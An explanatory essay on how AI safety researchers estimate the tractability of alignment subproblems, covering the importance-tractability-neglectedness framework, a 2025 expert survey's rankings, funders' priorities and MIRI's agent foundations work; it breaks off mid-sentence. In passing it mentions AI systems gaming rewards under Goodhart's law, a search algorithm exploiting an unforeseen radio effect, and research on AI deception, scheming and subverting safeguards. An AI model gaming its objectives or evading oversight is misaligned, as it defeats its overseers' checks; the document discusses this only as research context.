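# How AI safety researchers judge which technical problems are tractable

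## What tractability means and how it is estimated

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend. It is a central part of AI safety, the wider field that works to prevent serious harm from AI. Nobody has a method that would solve alignment all at once, so researchers divide it into subproblems that a person or team can work on separately. They do not agree on a single list. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a sequence of essays on research strategy by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks and others, names eleven, including honest AI, anomaly detection and machine learning for cyberdefence.

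Researchers disagree most about four areas. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people, or weaker models, judge work they could not evaluate without help. Adversarial robustness is correct behaviour on inputs that someone has chosen to cause an error. Agent foundations is mathematical theory about what agents, goals and reasoning are, which its practitioners intend as groundwork for alignment. A researcher choosing among these areas has to consider both how much good success would do and how tractable the problem is, meaning how much progress a few more years of work would bring.

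### Three factors and a worked example

The usual definition comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and working time do the most good. Its funders and career advisers needed a way to compare problems as different as malaria and nuclear war. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, written by a careers-advice organisation, gives the quantitative version, which has three factors:

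- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Researcher-hours can stand in for dollars throughout.

The percentage increase in the second line is 100% by convention, so tractability is the expected fraction of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. "Expected" is meant in the statistical sense, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. 80,000 Hours, which calls tractability "solvability", adopted this definition in place of an earlier qualitative score.

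A hypothetical example shows how tractability and neglectedness interact. Problem A receives $10M a year, and each doubling of its funding solves 10% of the problem. Problem B receives $1M a year, and each doubling solves only 2%. An extra $1M increases A's funding by a factor of 1.1, which is 0.1375 of a doubling (the base-2 logarithm of 1.1), and so solves about 1.4% of A. The same $1M doubles B's funding and solves 2% of B. The extra $1M solves more of B, even though A is five times as tractable, because B is ten times as neglected.

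The extra million would do more good in A if solving A were worth more than about 1.45 times as much as solving B. Even if the two matter equally, B is the better choice only for the first extra million. A second would take B from $2M to $3M, which is 0.585 of a doubling and solves about 1.2% of the problem, less than a million would solve in A. When every doubling solves the same fraction, the value of the next dollar is proportional to importance times tractability, divided by what the problem already receives. A funder who controlled all the money would therefore split it in proportion to importance times tractability. If A and B matter equally, that means five dollars on A for every dollar on B.

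*Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the framework, objects that it is empty because its terms cancel to leave only good done per dollar. That seems too strong, since nobody can estimate good done per dollar directly for a research field, and people can at least argue about the separate terms. A narrower objection in the essay is harder to answer. If nobody works on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, so the formula is undefined. For a brand-new subproblem, one has to ask directly what the first few people would achieve.

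### The hundredfold range

The scoring tables at 80,000 Hours allow importance to vary over eight orders of magnitude, neglectedness over six and tractability over four. Thomas Kwa, in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), argues that four is too many for the problems people spend time analysing. His baseline is a problem where doubling the resources solves 10% of it. If a problem is ten times less tractable, each doubling solves 1%, so solving a tenth of it takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources. Kwa thinks that most problems with any solution are easier than this. He suggests that with a thousand times the resources, humanity would have far better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline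 would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare among those that are also large and neglected. He therefore concludes that for most problems, doubling the resources solves between 1% and 100%.

If Kwa is right, calling a problem a hundred times less tractable than the alternatives is a strong claim, and anyone who makes it needs a more specific reason than that the problem looks very hard.

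The argument depends on logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling buys about the same amount of progress. Owen Cotton-Barratt made the case for that assumption in a series of essays beginning with the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He models a problem as having a fixed difficulty D: spend less than D and nothing happens, spend D and the problem is solved. For problems such as fusion power, or writing down a concrete description of human values, nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for that degree of ignorance is that no tenfold range contains more than 30% of the probability. A distribution so wide is fairly flat on a logarithmic scale, and he approximates it as exactly flat between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches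 z is then

ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

which rises by the same amount with every doubling of z. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the difficulty lies somewhere between $1M and $10 billion. That is a span of four factors of ten, and each doubling within it adds about 7.5 percentage points, not far from Kwa's baseline. If the first $100M brings no success, half the span is gone, and the next doubling has roughly a 15% chance. All this supposes that a solution exists. Where that is in doubt, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying the value of the work by the probability that it does.

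Alignment resembles a field of many problems more than a single problem, and Cotton-Barratt has a second argument for fields. If difficulties are spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and hard problems are on average worth as much as easy ones, then each tenfold band of difficulty contains about the same total benefit and takes about ten times as much work to solve as the band below it. Returns are therefore logarithmic again, this time in actual benefit as well as expected benefit.

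The evidence for the rule is suggestive. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate while the resources going into science grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed the same pattern. The rule fits worst at the beginning and end of a field's life. A study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, and closer to the square root in young ones, where returns diminish more slowly. Alignment is a young field, so the rule may understate what extra people would achieve there. The assumption that difficulty and value are unrelated is more worrying. Critics who accuse AI safety of streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy rather than because they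 matter, in effect reject this assumption.

### When the range does not apply

Kwa lists exceptions. Some problems have linear returns. Clearing rubbish from a yard, for example, costs about the same per load no matter how much others have already spent. For such problems, it is simpler to drop neglectedness and estimate directly what share of the problem each dollar solves. Other problems may be unsolvable in principle, as teleportation is if the laws of physics forbid it.

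Some problems have no plan of attack, meaning no first step that somebody can take with known methods. Even if physics permits teleportation, no current theory shows how, so a researcher could do little except study a neighbouring branch of physics and hope it helps. Kwa takes the example from the mathematician Richard Hamming, who spent thirty years at Bell Labs. In a March 1986 talk, printed as Hamming (2008), *You and Your Research*, he said that nobody at Bell Labs had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. In his view, these were "not important problems because we do not have an attack."

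Hamming was using "important" in an unusual sense, in which a problem counts as important only if there is a way to attack it. In terms of the three factors, teleportation scores very high on importance and close to zero on tractability. His advice was also less dismissive than the quotation alone suggests. He said the best scientists keep in mind ten or twenty important problems that they are still looking for a way to attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. On that view, researchers should regularly think about a problem they can't yet attack, but put little work into it for now.

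Readers of Kwa's essay cautioned more generally that logarithmic returns are a default assumption for when little is known about a problem, and that specific knowledge should override it. One commenter gave the example of the first COVID vaccines. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have made a difference. Another pointed out that extreme neglect is a warning sign, because it can mean that others looked and found no way to make progress, or that no organisation exists that could spend the money. A reader also applied the reasoning to alignment, which had already received 100,000 hours of work, equivalent to twenty people working half-time for five years, without any consensus on a solution. That is some evidence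 that the problem is difficult, although on Cotton-Barratt's model it only rules out the lower end of the range of possible difficulty.

*ITN 201* (2025), a later essay by a writer who signs as Lizka, shows how the hundredfold rule can be misapplied. If someone widens the definition of a modest problem to include neighbouring problems that are a thousand times as valuable but hopeless, importance rises a thousandfold. Under the rule, tractability can fall at most a hundredfold, so the problem now looks at least ten times more attractive, even though the money would still go to the same work. Lizka adds that an approach may have a ceiling. In her view, no amount of spending on technical alignment research would bring the risk from rogue AI close to zero, so the quantity to estimate is the fraction of the problem that the approach can reach.

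The definition of the problem matters at least as much for subproblems of alignment. "Interpretability" can mean finding some recognisable concepts inside a network or understanding a network well enough to certify that it is safe. Doubling the number of researchers might achieve much of the first goal but very little of the second. An advocate who combines the tractability of the first goal with the importance of the second will get a very high score that applies to neither.

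### What researchers look for

80,000 Hours calls solvability typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast, whereas one can look up what a problem costs the world or how many people work on it. For well-worn interventions like bed nets there is past experience to go on. Where a solution needs new techniques, the scores are judgement calls, ideally informed by a survey of experts. (AI safety got such a survey in 2025, with a definition of tractability of its own.) Behind the judgement calls lie working criteria, which researchers seldom write down as a list and seldom apply all together:

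- The problem has a plan of attack, in Hamming's sense.
- The feedback loop is fast: a researcher can try something, see whether it worked and correct it, many times over within a project.
- A test system exists today, so that nobody has to wait for a more advanced AI before running the first experiment.
- Other people can check a claim of success, by a measurement or by a proof.
- The problem is separable, so that a team can make progress on it without first solving the rest of alignment. Cotton-Barratt's warning applies here: one sub-question may carry nearly all the difficulty, and progress on the others is then only a small help.
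- The results should carry over to future systems, which may be far more capable than today's and built differently.

The fourth essay of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, titled *Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities*, combines several of these into the advice to work at the boundary between order and disorder. In a completely disordered area, nobody can say what the problem is or recognise an advance, and the essay places much of the work on "futuristic" risks in this category. Once an area is completely ordered, its methods are settled and others have already made the easy gains. To find the boundary, the essay suggests asking whether the area has seen substantial developments in the past year, whether it is still unclear which changes of method will work, and whether someone has come close to making something work without fully succeeding.

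Their main example is the design of metrics. A metric lets a field's members tell whether they are making progress, which they can hardly do without one, and lets many people work on improving the same number. Whoever designs it turns some disorder into order and steers much of other people's effort towards whatever the metric happens to capture. The paper also recommends keeping a list of projects that do not work yet and returning to it whenever the field changes, much as Hamming did with his ten or twenty problems.

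### Why the criteria conflict

Most of the criteria favour work on today's models, and only the last concerns the systems that alignment researchers mainly worry about. This has led to a long-standing division of labour between empirical work, which experiments on models can settle, and conceptual work, which consists of definitions, arguments and proofs. An experiment gives an answer within weeks, but only about a present-day model, and the answer may not hold for a much more capable successor. A theorem about ideal reasoners may apply to any future system or to none that anyone will build, and researchers have no experiment that would show which.

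*Pragmatic AI Safety* favors empirical research. It argues that research which starts by imagining a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and asks for a proof of its safety gets extremely sparse feedback, and rules out in advance the tinkering by which engineers usually discover what matters. It admits that the relevance of experiments on present systems to existential risk is harder to see at a glance. It also describes pre-paradigmatic research as "not highly scalable to many researchers". Research is pre-paradigmatic when the people doing it have not agreed on its basic questions, its methods or what would count as success. The point about scale is in effect a claim about tractability, because doubling the number of researchers in such a field would add little progress. The obvious objection is that fields become paradigmatic only because people worked on them beforehand.

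Researchers also disagree, less visibly, about what "a share of the problem" means. The formulas give a half-solved problem roughly half the value of a fully solved one. That is fair for much of engineering, and *Pragmatic AI Safety* argues that it holds for alignment too, since a system that is 99.99% safe is far better than one that is 99.9% safe, and risk falls step by step. *Against neglectedness* describes another class of problems, in which nearly all the value comes from solving the last piece, and suggests that friendly AI might belong to it if any flaw in the design could still be catastrophic. People who hold this second view can see a metric improve every year without concluding that the danger has fallen. They will also rate the same research as less tractable than their colleagues do, even when they accept the same experimental results.

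A safety score can improve for reasons that have nothing to do with safety research. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, more accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at noticing anomalous inputs. A team can report progress on anomaly detection just by building a better classifier, which commercial laboratories would have done anyway. Tractability concerns how much progress additional effort produces, so this kind of gain should not count towards it. *Pragmatic AI Safety* asks researchers to show that a method moves the safety score above this trend. It points out that there is room to do so, because on the trend alone even perfect accuracy would bring anomaly detection only to about 88% on its usual scale.

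The other difficulty is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it as a target. The law applies both to AI systems, which may learn to raise a reward without doing what it was supposed to encourage, and to researchers competing on a benchmark. The more clearly a field can check its successes, the harder its members optimise the measure, and the less the next gain may mean. Hendrycks and his co-authors take the law to show that a measure needs correcting as this pressure grows, through better models of what matters or detectors that catch gaming. They warn against reading it as proof that every objective must fail. The law also applies to proxy tasks, which have an objective result on today's models and stand in for a goal nobody can yet test. These tasks meet the criteria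 of fast feedback and checkable success, but someone still has to find out by separate means whether the goal is getting closer.

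## The 2025 expert survey of importance and tractability

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most systematic attempt yet to quantify these judgements. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) collected ratings from 53 researchers on the importance and tractability of the branches of technical safety and security work. Earlier surveys covered AI risk in general or governance, and earlier reviews described the technical field without ranking its parts.

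### The respondents and the questions

The survey covers 105 technical research areas in 20 categories and deliberately excludes governance and policy. The list started from a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and was finalized after conversations with about fifteen experts and a pilot.

Of the 515 people invited to take the survey, 53 responded between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Most of those invited had written papers that served as examples of the research areas. Each respondent picked one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas inside them, skipping any they did not know well. This produced 546 assessments, about ten per person and five per area. Among respondents who described their background, roughly half worked in universities and 84% came from machine learning or computer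 science.

The ratings ran from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and applied to two statements:

- Importance: solving the area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm means more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion of economic damage.
- Tractability: an additional targeted investment of about $10M over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on the area's challenges.

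O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two mean ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

The survey's definition makes measurable progress a condition of tractability, whereas most researchers treat the ability to check a claim of success as one criterion among several. Someone who expects $10M to really clarify what it means for a machine to have goals, but knows no way to measure that progress, should therefore disagree with the survey's statement. The definition also favors evaluation research, because its products are measurements.

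The fixed sum also mixes tractability with neglectedness. Suppose each doubling of funding solves the same share of two areas, but one would otherwise receive $2M over the next two years and the other $100M. Another $10M is about 2.6 doublings for the small area and 0.14 of a doubling for the large one, so it buys nearly nineteen times as much progress in the small area. A careful rater would give the small area a higher tractability score, even though both areas respond equally well to each doubling. A donor with $10M may find this score more useful than one that measures tractability alone. But adjusting it for neglectedness again would count neglectedness twice, and a low score could mean that an area is hard, expensive or already well funded.

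The scale also measures how strongly respondents agree that the money would buy a worthwhile advance, not how much progress it would buy. A respondent who is sure of one worthwhile advance should answer 5, while one who sees an even chance of a transformative result might answer 3. Mean tractability ranges only from 2.33 to 4.33 across the 76 areas, less than a factor of two, whereas Kwa's argument allows for a factor of a hundred. The promise scores can therefore at best rank the areas, and a score of 20 does not mean that an area is twice as good a use of money as one with a score of 10.

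The threshold for importance is low by the standards of people who worry about human extinction, because a cyberattack that costs $10 billion meets it. The statement also assumes that someone implements the solutions. This assumption favors evaluations, since a test that detects a dangerous capability prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result.

### How the areas scored

The table lists the leading evaluation and monitoring areas, followed by those related to interpretability, scalable oversight, agent foundations and robustness, and two from deep learning theory. The number of raters is in brackets.

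| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
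| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 5 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.57 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
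| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 | 47 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 10.96 | 59 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 | 51 |
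| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 | 65 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 2.67 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 8.89 | 68 |
| Optimisation and loss landscape analysis | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which new capabilities will appear as models grow. Most of the areas just below it involve testing for potentially harmful capabilities or monitoring what AI agents do. The paper counts nine of the top fifteen areas as involving evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms. The wording of the tractability statement probably contributed to their high rankings but can't fully explain them, because the same areas also have some of the highest ratings for importance.

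Some respondents had doubts about parts of the areas they rated highly. One concern about latent capabilities, which are abilities a model has but does not show in ordinary tests, was that researchers may detect the ones they already suspect but miss those nobody has thought of. A respondent who commented on scaling worried that better forecasts would also help developers build more capable systems, a risk for which the promise score makes no deduction.

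Ratings vary widely across areas of interpretability. The area that covers testing the reliability of interpretability methods and using them ranked 13th, with a tractability score of 4.00. Feature and circuit analysis, which tries to identify the concepts a network represents and the internal mechanisms that process them, ranked 60th, with a score of 3.17.

Experts rated the proposals for scalable oversight similarly, as fairly high in importance and middling in tractability. In debate, AI models argue against each other and a person judges. Iterated distillation and amplification splits a hard task into pieces that a person can handle with a weaker AI's help, trains a new model on the combined results, and repeats the process with the new model as helper. Neither ranked near the top. Debate, at 32nd, was the highest of the five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category. Yet O'Brien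 and colleagues advise funders to back "scalable oversight tools" within two years, citing high promise and strong consensus. This advice makes sense only if it refers to the monitoring of agents, which is in a different category and ranked fourth.

Embedded agency, the part of agent foundations that studies agents that are part of the world they reason about, scored 3.09 for tractability from eleven raters. Most areas had fewer raters. All eleven had chosen the category on theoretical foundations and provable safety, so the group should have included people sympathetic to theory. But the category also covers formal verification and control theory, so some of them were probably rating work outside their own field.

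Adversarial robustness to perturbations is a useful test of whether easily measured progress is enough for an area to be rated highly. Researchers can count how often a small, deliberately chosen change to an input causes an error. The area still received only 3.00 for tractability and 3.25 for importance, though just four people rated it.

The paper describes theoretical work as clustered at the bottom, which is correct for deep learning theory, but the low ranks come mainly from low importance ratings. Theoretical foundations of deep learning was rated more tractable than eliciting latent knowledge (3.33 against 3.25). Research on the mathematical limits of the transformer, the design underlying current language models, scored 3.67 for tractability and only 2.33 for importance. The raters thought progress was possible but would not do much to prevent harm. Only three people rated each of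 these two theoretical areas, so this is only weak evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues also list areas rated much higher for importance than for tractability. The gap is widest for controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), at 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, followed by security of the supply chain for hardware and software, at 4.57 and 3.00. The list also includes mechanistic understanding of reasoning and eliciting latent knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the hard areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. That is plausible for security engineering, because people know roughly what they would build, but much less clear for eliciting latent knowledge. Its mean tractability of 3.25 is just on the agreeing side of neutral, so the raters as a group neither endorsed nor ruled out significant advances for $10M. That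 score is consistent with a problem that needs more money, but also with one that researchers have no plan for solving, for which $100M might not be enough either.

### Where the experts agreed

The experts agreed most closely on the tractability of detecting latent capabilities. Their sixteen ratings had a mean of 4.25 and a variance of 0.20, which gives a standard error (the typical gap between the mean of a sample this size and the mean of a much larger group of similar experts) of about 0.11. The mean is therefore a fairly reliable estimate of what people in this field believe. The other areas with the closest agreement were multi-agent security, validating and applying interpretability, evaluation methodology, and oversight of LLM agents.

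Respondents disagreed most about building verifiable and robust AI architectures, meaning systems designed from the start so that engineers can prove things about their behaviour. The twelve tractability ratings for this area have a mean of 3.33 and a variance of 2.97. On a five-point scale, a variance that large requires several answers near each end, so few respondents can have held the middle position that the mean suggests. Feature and circuit analysis had the next-highest disagreement, with a variance of 2.17 across six tractability ratings. Its standard error is about 0.6, so the mean of a larger group could plausibly fall anywhere from 2 to 4.4. The survey therefore gives very little guidance on whether this branch of interpretability is tractable, though it does show that specialists in the field were already deeply divided about it in early 2025.

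### How firm the ranking is

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and its rank from first to third. A 3 would have put it sixth. Sixteen people rated the importance of latent capabilities, so if one of them had rated it a point lower, that area's score would have fallen by only about a quarter of a point and its rank by one place.

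The perfect 5.00 for mechanistic understanding of reasoning is just as fragile, and it is probably not independent of the first-placed area's score. Both areas belong to a category in which no area had more than four raters and four of the seven had too few to rank, so the same three people may well have given both perfect scores.

The paper's list of the fifteen most promising areas also doesn't match its stated rule, which requires a mean of at least 4.0 on both statements. Two of the listed areas, safety in multi-agent interactions (3.86) and mechanistic understanding of reasoning (3.50), score too low on tractability. Two areas that meet the rule are missing, communication and transparency between agents (4.00 and 4.25) and pluralistic value alignment (4.00 and 4.00). The published list is the top fifteen areas by promise score. Applying the rule would also give fifteen areas, with the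 two missing areas replacing the two that fail.

The summary counts eight areas as important but not tractable, while the detailed table has nine. The summary probably omits iterated distillation and amplification, since it sorts the eight into security engineering and deep understanding of models, and this area fits neither group. Mechanistic understanding of reasoning appears on both the list of promising areas and the list of hard ones. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but a funder who copied the top fifteen would be using a different rule from the stated one.

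A more serious weakness is that respondents chose what to rate. O'Brien and colleagues invited people who had published in an area and asked them to stay within their expertise. This keeps out uninformed opinions, but it means that evaluation specialists rated evaluation and theorists rated theory. The team hoped that everyone would be biased towards their own work to a similar degree. Nobody can check this because the survey was anonymous, and there is no strong reason to expect it, since a young field with quick results may attract more confident people than one that has been stuck for years. The comparison within interpretability is therefore more trustworthy than one between interpretability and cyber evaluations, because largely the same people rated all the interpretability areas.

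The result that the survey presents as most encouraging is that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements. Self-selection weakens this result too, because researchers usually believe that their own field contains something worth funding.

The gaps in coverage also follow a pattern. The ranking omits twenty-nine areas for lack of ratings, including every area in fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. It also omits evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research, although the other three areas in that category all finished in the top five. An area's absence from the ranking is therefore not evidence about its merits. Respondents also proposed sixteen research directions that were missing from the original list of 105.

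The survey team planned to explore a continuously updated version, and noted that new kinds of reasoning model had raised new problems before publication. By October 2026, neither a second edition nor any other survey that ranks technical areas in comparable detail had appeared.

### How funders choose

Funders do not rank areas the way the survey does, though at least one, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the same concepts. The work described in MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page about placements from a training programme for AI safety researchers, includes assessing the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grant areas in writing. According to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168M in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Giving $10M to each of the survey's top fifteen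 areas would take $150M.

Open Philanthropy set out its technical priorities in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which offered about $40M over five months for work in 21 areas. The funder starred its eight favourite areas and set a high bar for funding three others: more transparent model architectures, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI (including the nature of agency), and new agendas for aligning superintelligence.

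Tractability was the main reason for the high bar. In a companion guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) says the intellectual appeal of both transparent architectures and conceptual research has historically been "out of proportion to its tractability". It adds that its staff may lack the expertise to tell a useful proposal from one that misses the point. A lack of expertise at the funder lowers the expected value of a grant, even though it doesn't make the problem itself less tractable. Anyone proposing a new agenda for superintelligence had to make a strong case that its central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback.

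The same funder argues that today's techniques may fail on systems much more capable than people, and that fixing this seems to require fundamental research. So it did not consider the three areas unimportant. Nor was it against theory in general, since one of the eight starred topics is the mathematical problem of estimating the probability of a rare misbehaviour that random sampling would almost never find. The topic is attractive because researchers can first test a method on cases where sampling does work and compare its estimate with the right answer.

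Open Philanthropy wanted jailbreaks in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal, not ones in which the model just gets confused, because it expected developers to fix confusion anyway as they built better models. *Pragmatic AI Safety* uses the same reasoning to discount gains that would have happened without safety research.

The funder's choices partly match the survey. It starred practical applications of interpretability and tests of whether safeguards hold when an AI is trying to subvert them, and the corresponding survey areas ranked 13th and 15th. They differ most clearly on adversarial work, where the funder starred four of the five topics, while defence against jailbreaks ranked 51st in the survey and robustness to perturbations 65th. The funder was asking a somewhat different question from the survey, because it wanted to expose hidden misbehaviour and find alternatives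 to the standard defence, which it thought had failed. It also admitted that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. The survey's respondents similarly rated the fields they worked in.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, puts more weight on how neglected a research area is. In July 2025 it launched a fund called the Alignment Project, with grants of up to £1 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The institute explains in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Under that policy, a middling score in a survey of the community is no reason to avoid funding an area. The risk is that the community may have rated an area low because it really is intractable.

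UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the institute's topics from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute warns readers not to treat the amount of detail on a topic as a sign of its importance, since the detail mostly reflects what its staff and collaborators have worked on. It acknowledges that many of the questions concern scalable oversight and debate. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, was one of the three researchers who proposed debate in 2018.

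Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports that more than 800 applied in the first round. The average award was £450,000, so the survey's $10M would fund more than a dozen such grants. An area can contain a good project at that price even if $10M would not noticeably advance the area as a whole.

*Introducing AI Security Priorities* presents a paper on AI security that the security company Irregular wrote with the research organisation RAND and others, drawing on more than twenty experts. The paper has one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. The most important ones tend to need governments or deep technical research, and many of them are also among the hardest to carry out. One example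 is wide adoption of confidential computing, which uses special hardware to keep data and model weights secret while a computer is processing them. Respondents to the 2025 survey had also rated confidential computing higher for importance (4.57) than for tractability (3.43).

Keeping separate lists for importance and tractability preserves information that is lost when the two ratings are multiplied. Mechanistic understanding of reasoning and the validation of interpretability methods have the same promise score, 17.50, but validation has the higher tractability rating, so a donor who needs results within two years should prefer it. A donor who can wait a decade might reasonably choose mechanistic understanding, which all three of its raters gave the maximum importance rating.

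## Agent foundations: mathematical theory of agents at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the best-known research programme in agent foundations. According to Open Philanthropy, it began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mostly publicised the problem of AI safety, before turning to full-time technical research in 2013. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 2014) presented its research plan with six supporting papers.

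### The case for theory first

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) is unusual among research agendas in stating its criteria for choosing problems. Each problem had to be tractable, uncrowded, and useful for building aligned systems in particular rather than intelligent systems in general. It also had to be one that people could not safely hand over to an AI, whereas they might hand over computer vision.

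Soares and Fallenstein used "tractable" for problems that are "concrete and admit immediate progress". This is close to Hamming's idea of having an attack on a problem, but much weaker than the definition funders use, which depends on how much of the problem further work would solve. They thought researchers could make progress on their topics soon but were less sure that anyone could solve them fully.

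They also thought most of the engineering would have to wait until somebody had a design for a smarter-than-human system, but that researchers could start at once on stating precisely what such a system is supposed to do. They argued that testing alone would not be enough, citing a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio and amplified the signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board would have missed this solution, because nobody would have thought to simulate the radio.

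MIRI looked for gaps in existing theory by asking what it still could not do if the task were much easier. The essay *MIRI's Approach* describes a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write a program that would do this, although people do know how to solve many other AI tasks with that much computing power. For example, suppose a sealed, indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. The computer could treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict what it has observed, and choose the answers that the remaining programs predict will score best, giving simpler programs more weight.

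That method needs only the score a hypothesis predicts, so it never has to examine the rest of the hypothesis. The diamond-maker has no such score, so it has to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep identifying them after it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles. More computing power doesn't help with this, so the institute concluded that a concept was missing.

In MIRI's view, a researcher who can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power probably isn't ready to design an approximate solution. Its favourite precedent was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could in principle play perfectly, by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could complete that search, but practical chess programs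 search part of the same tree.

The chess precedent shows that such theory can be useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the theory has to come first. Soares and Fallenstein grant that applications came before theory in many fields, and argue only that this should not be allowed to happen in safety-critical work. Progress in chess was also slow. MIRI notes that 46 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion.

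### Logical uncertainty

The agenda's topics included how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, how it can trust successors smarter than itself, and how to build one that accepts correction. The institute's best-known result concerns logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows. For example, someone may know exactly which program a computer is running but not its output, because working it out would take too long. Any agent that thinks about the consequences of a plan faces the same kind of uncertainty.

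Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about mathematical facts. By one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If B is true, it is a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then also be certain of B, without having calculated the digit. The theory in effect assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. One could apply the law only after someone has proved the implication, but this doesn't settle what to believe before then.

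*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an imaginary stock market to describe how a reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the sentence. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its own prices. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's prices should become sensible well before the proofs arrive.

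The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Each term has an exact meaning:

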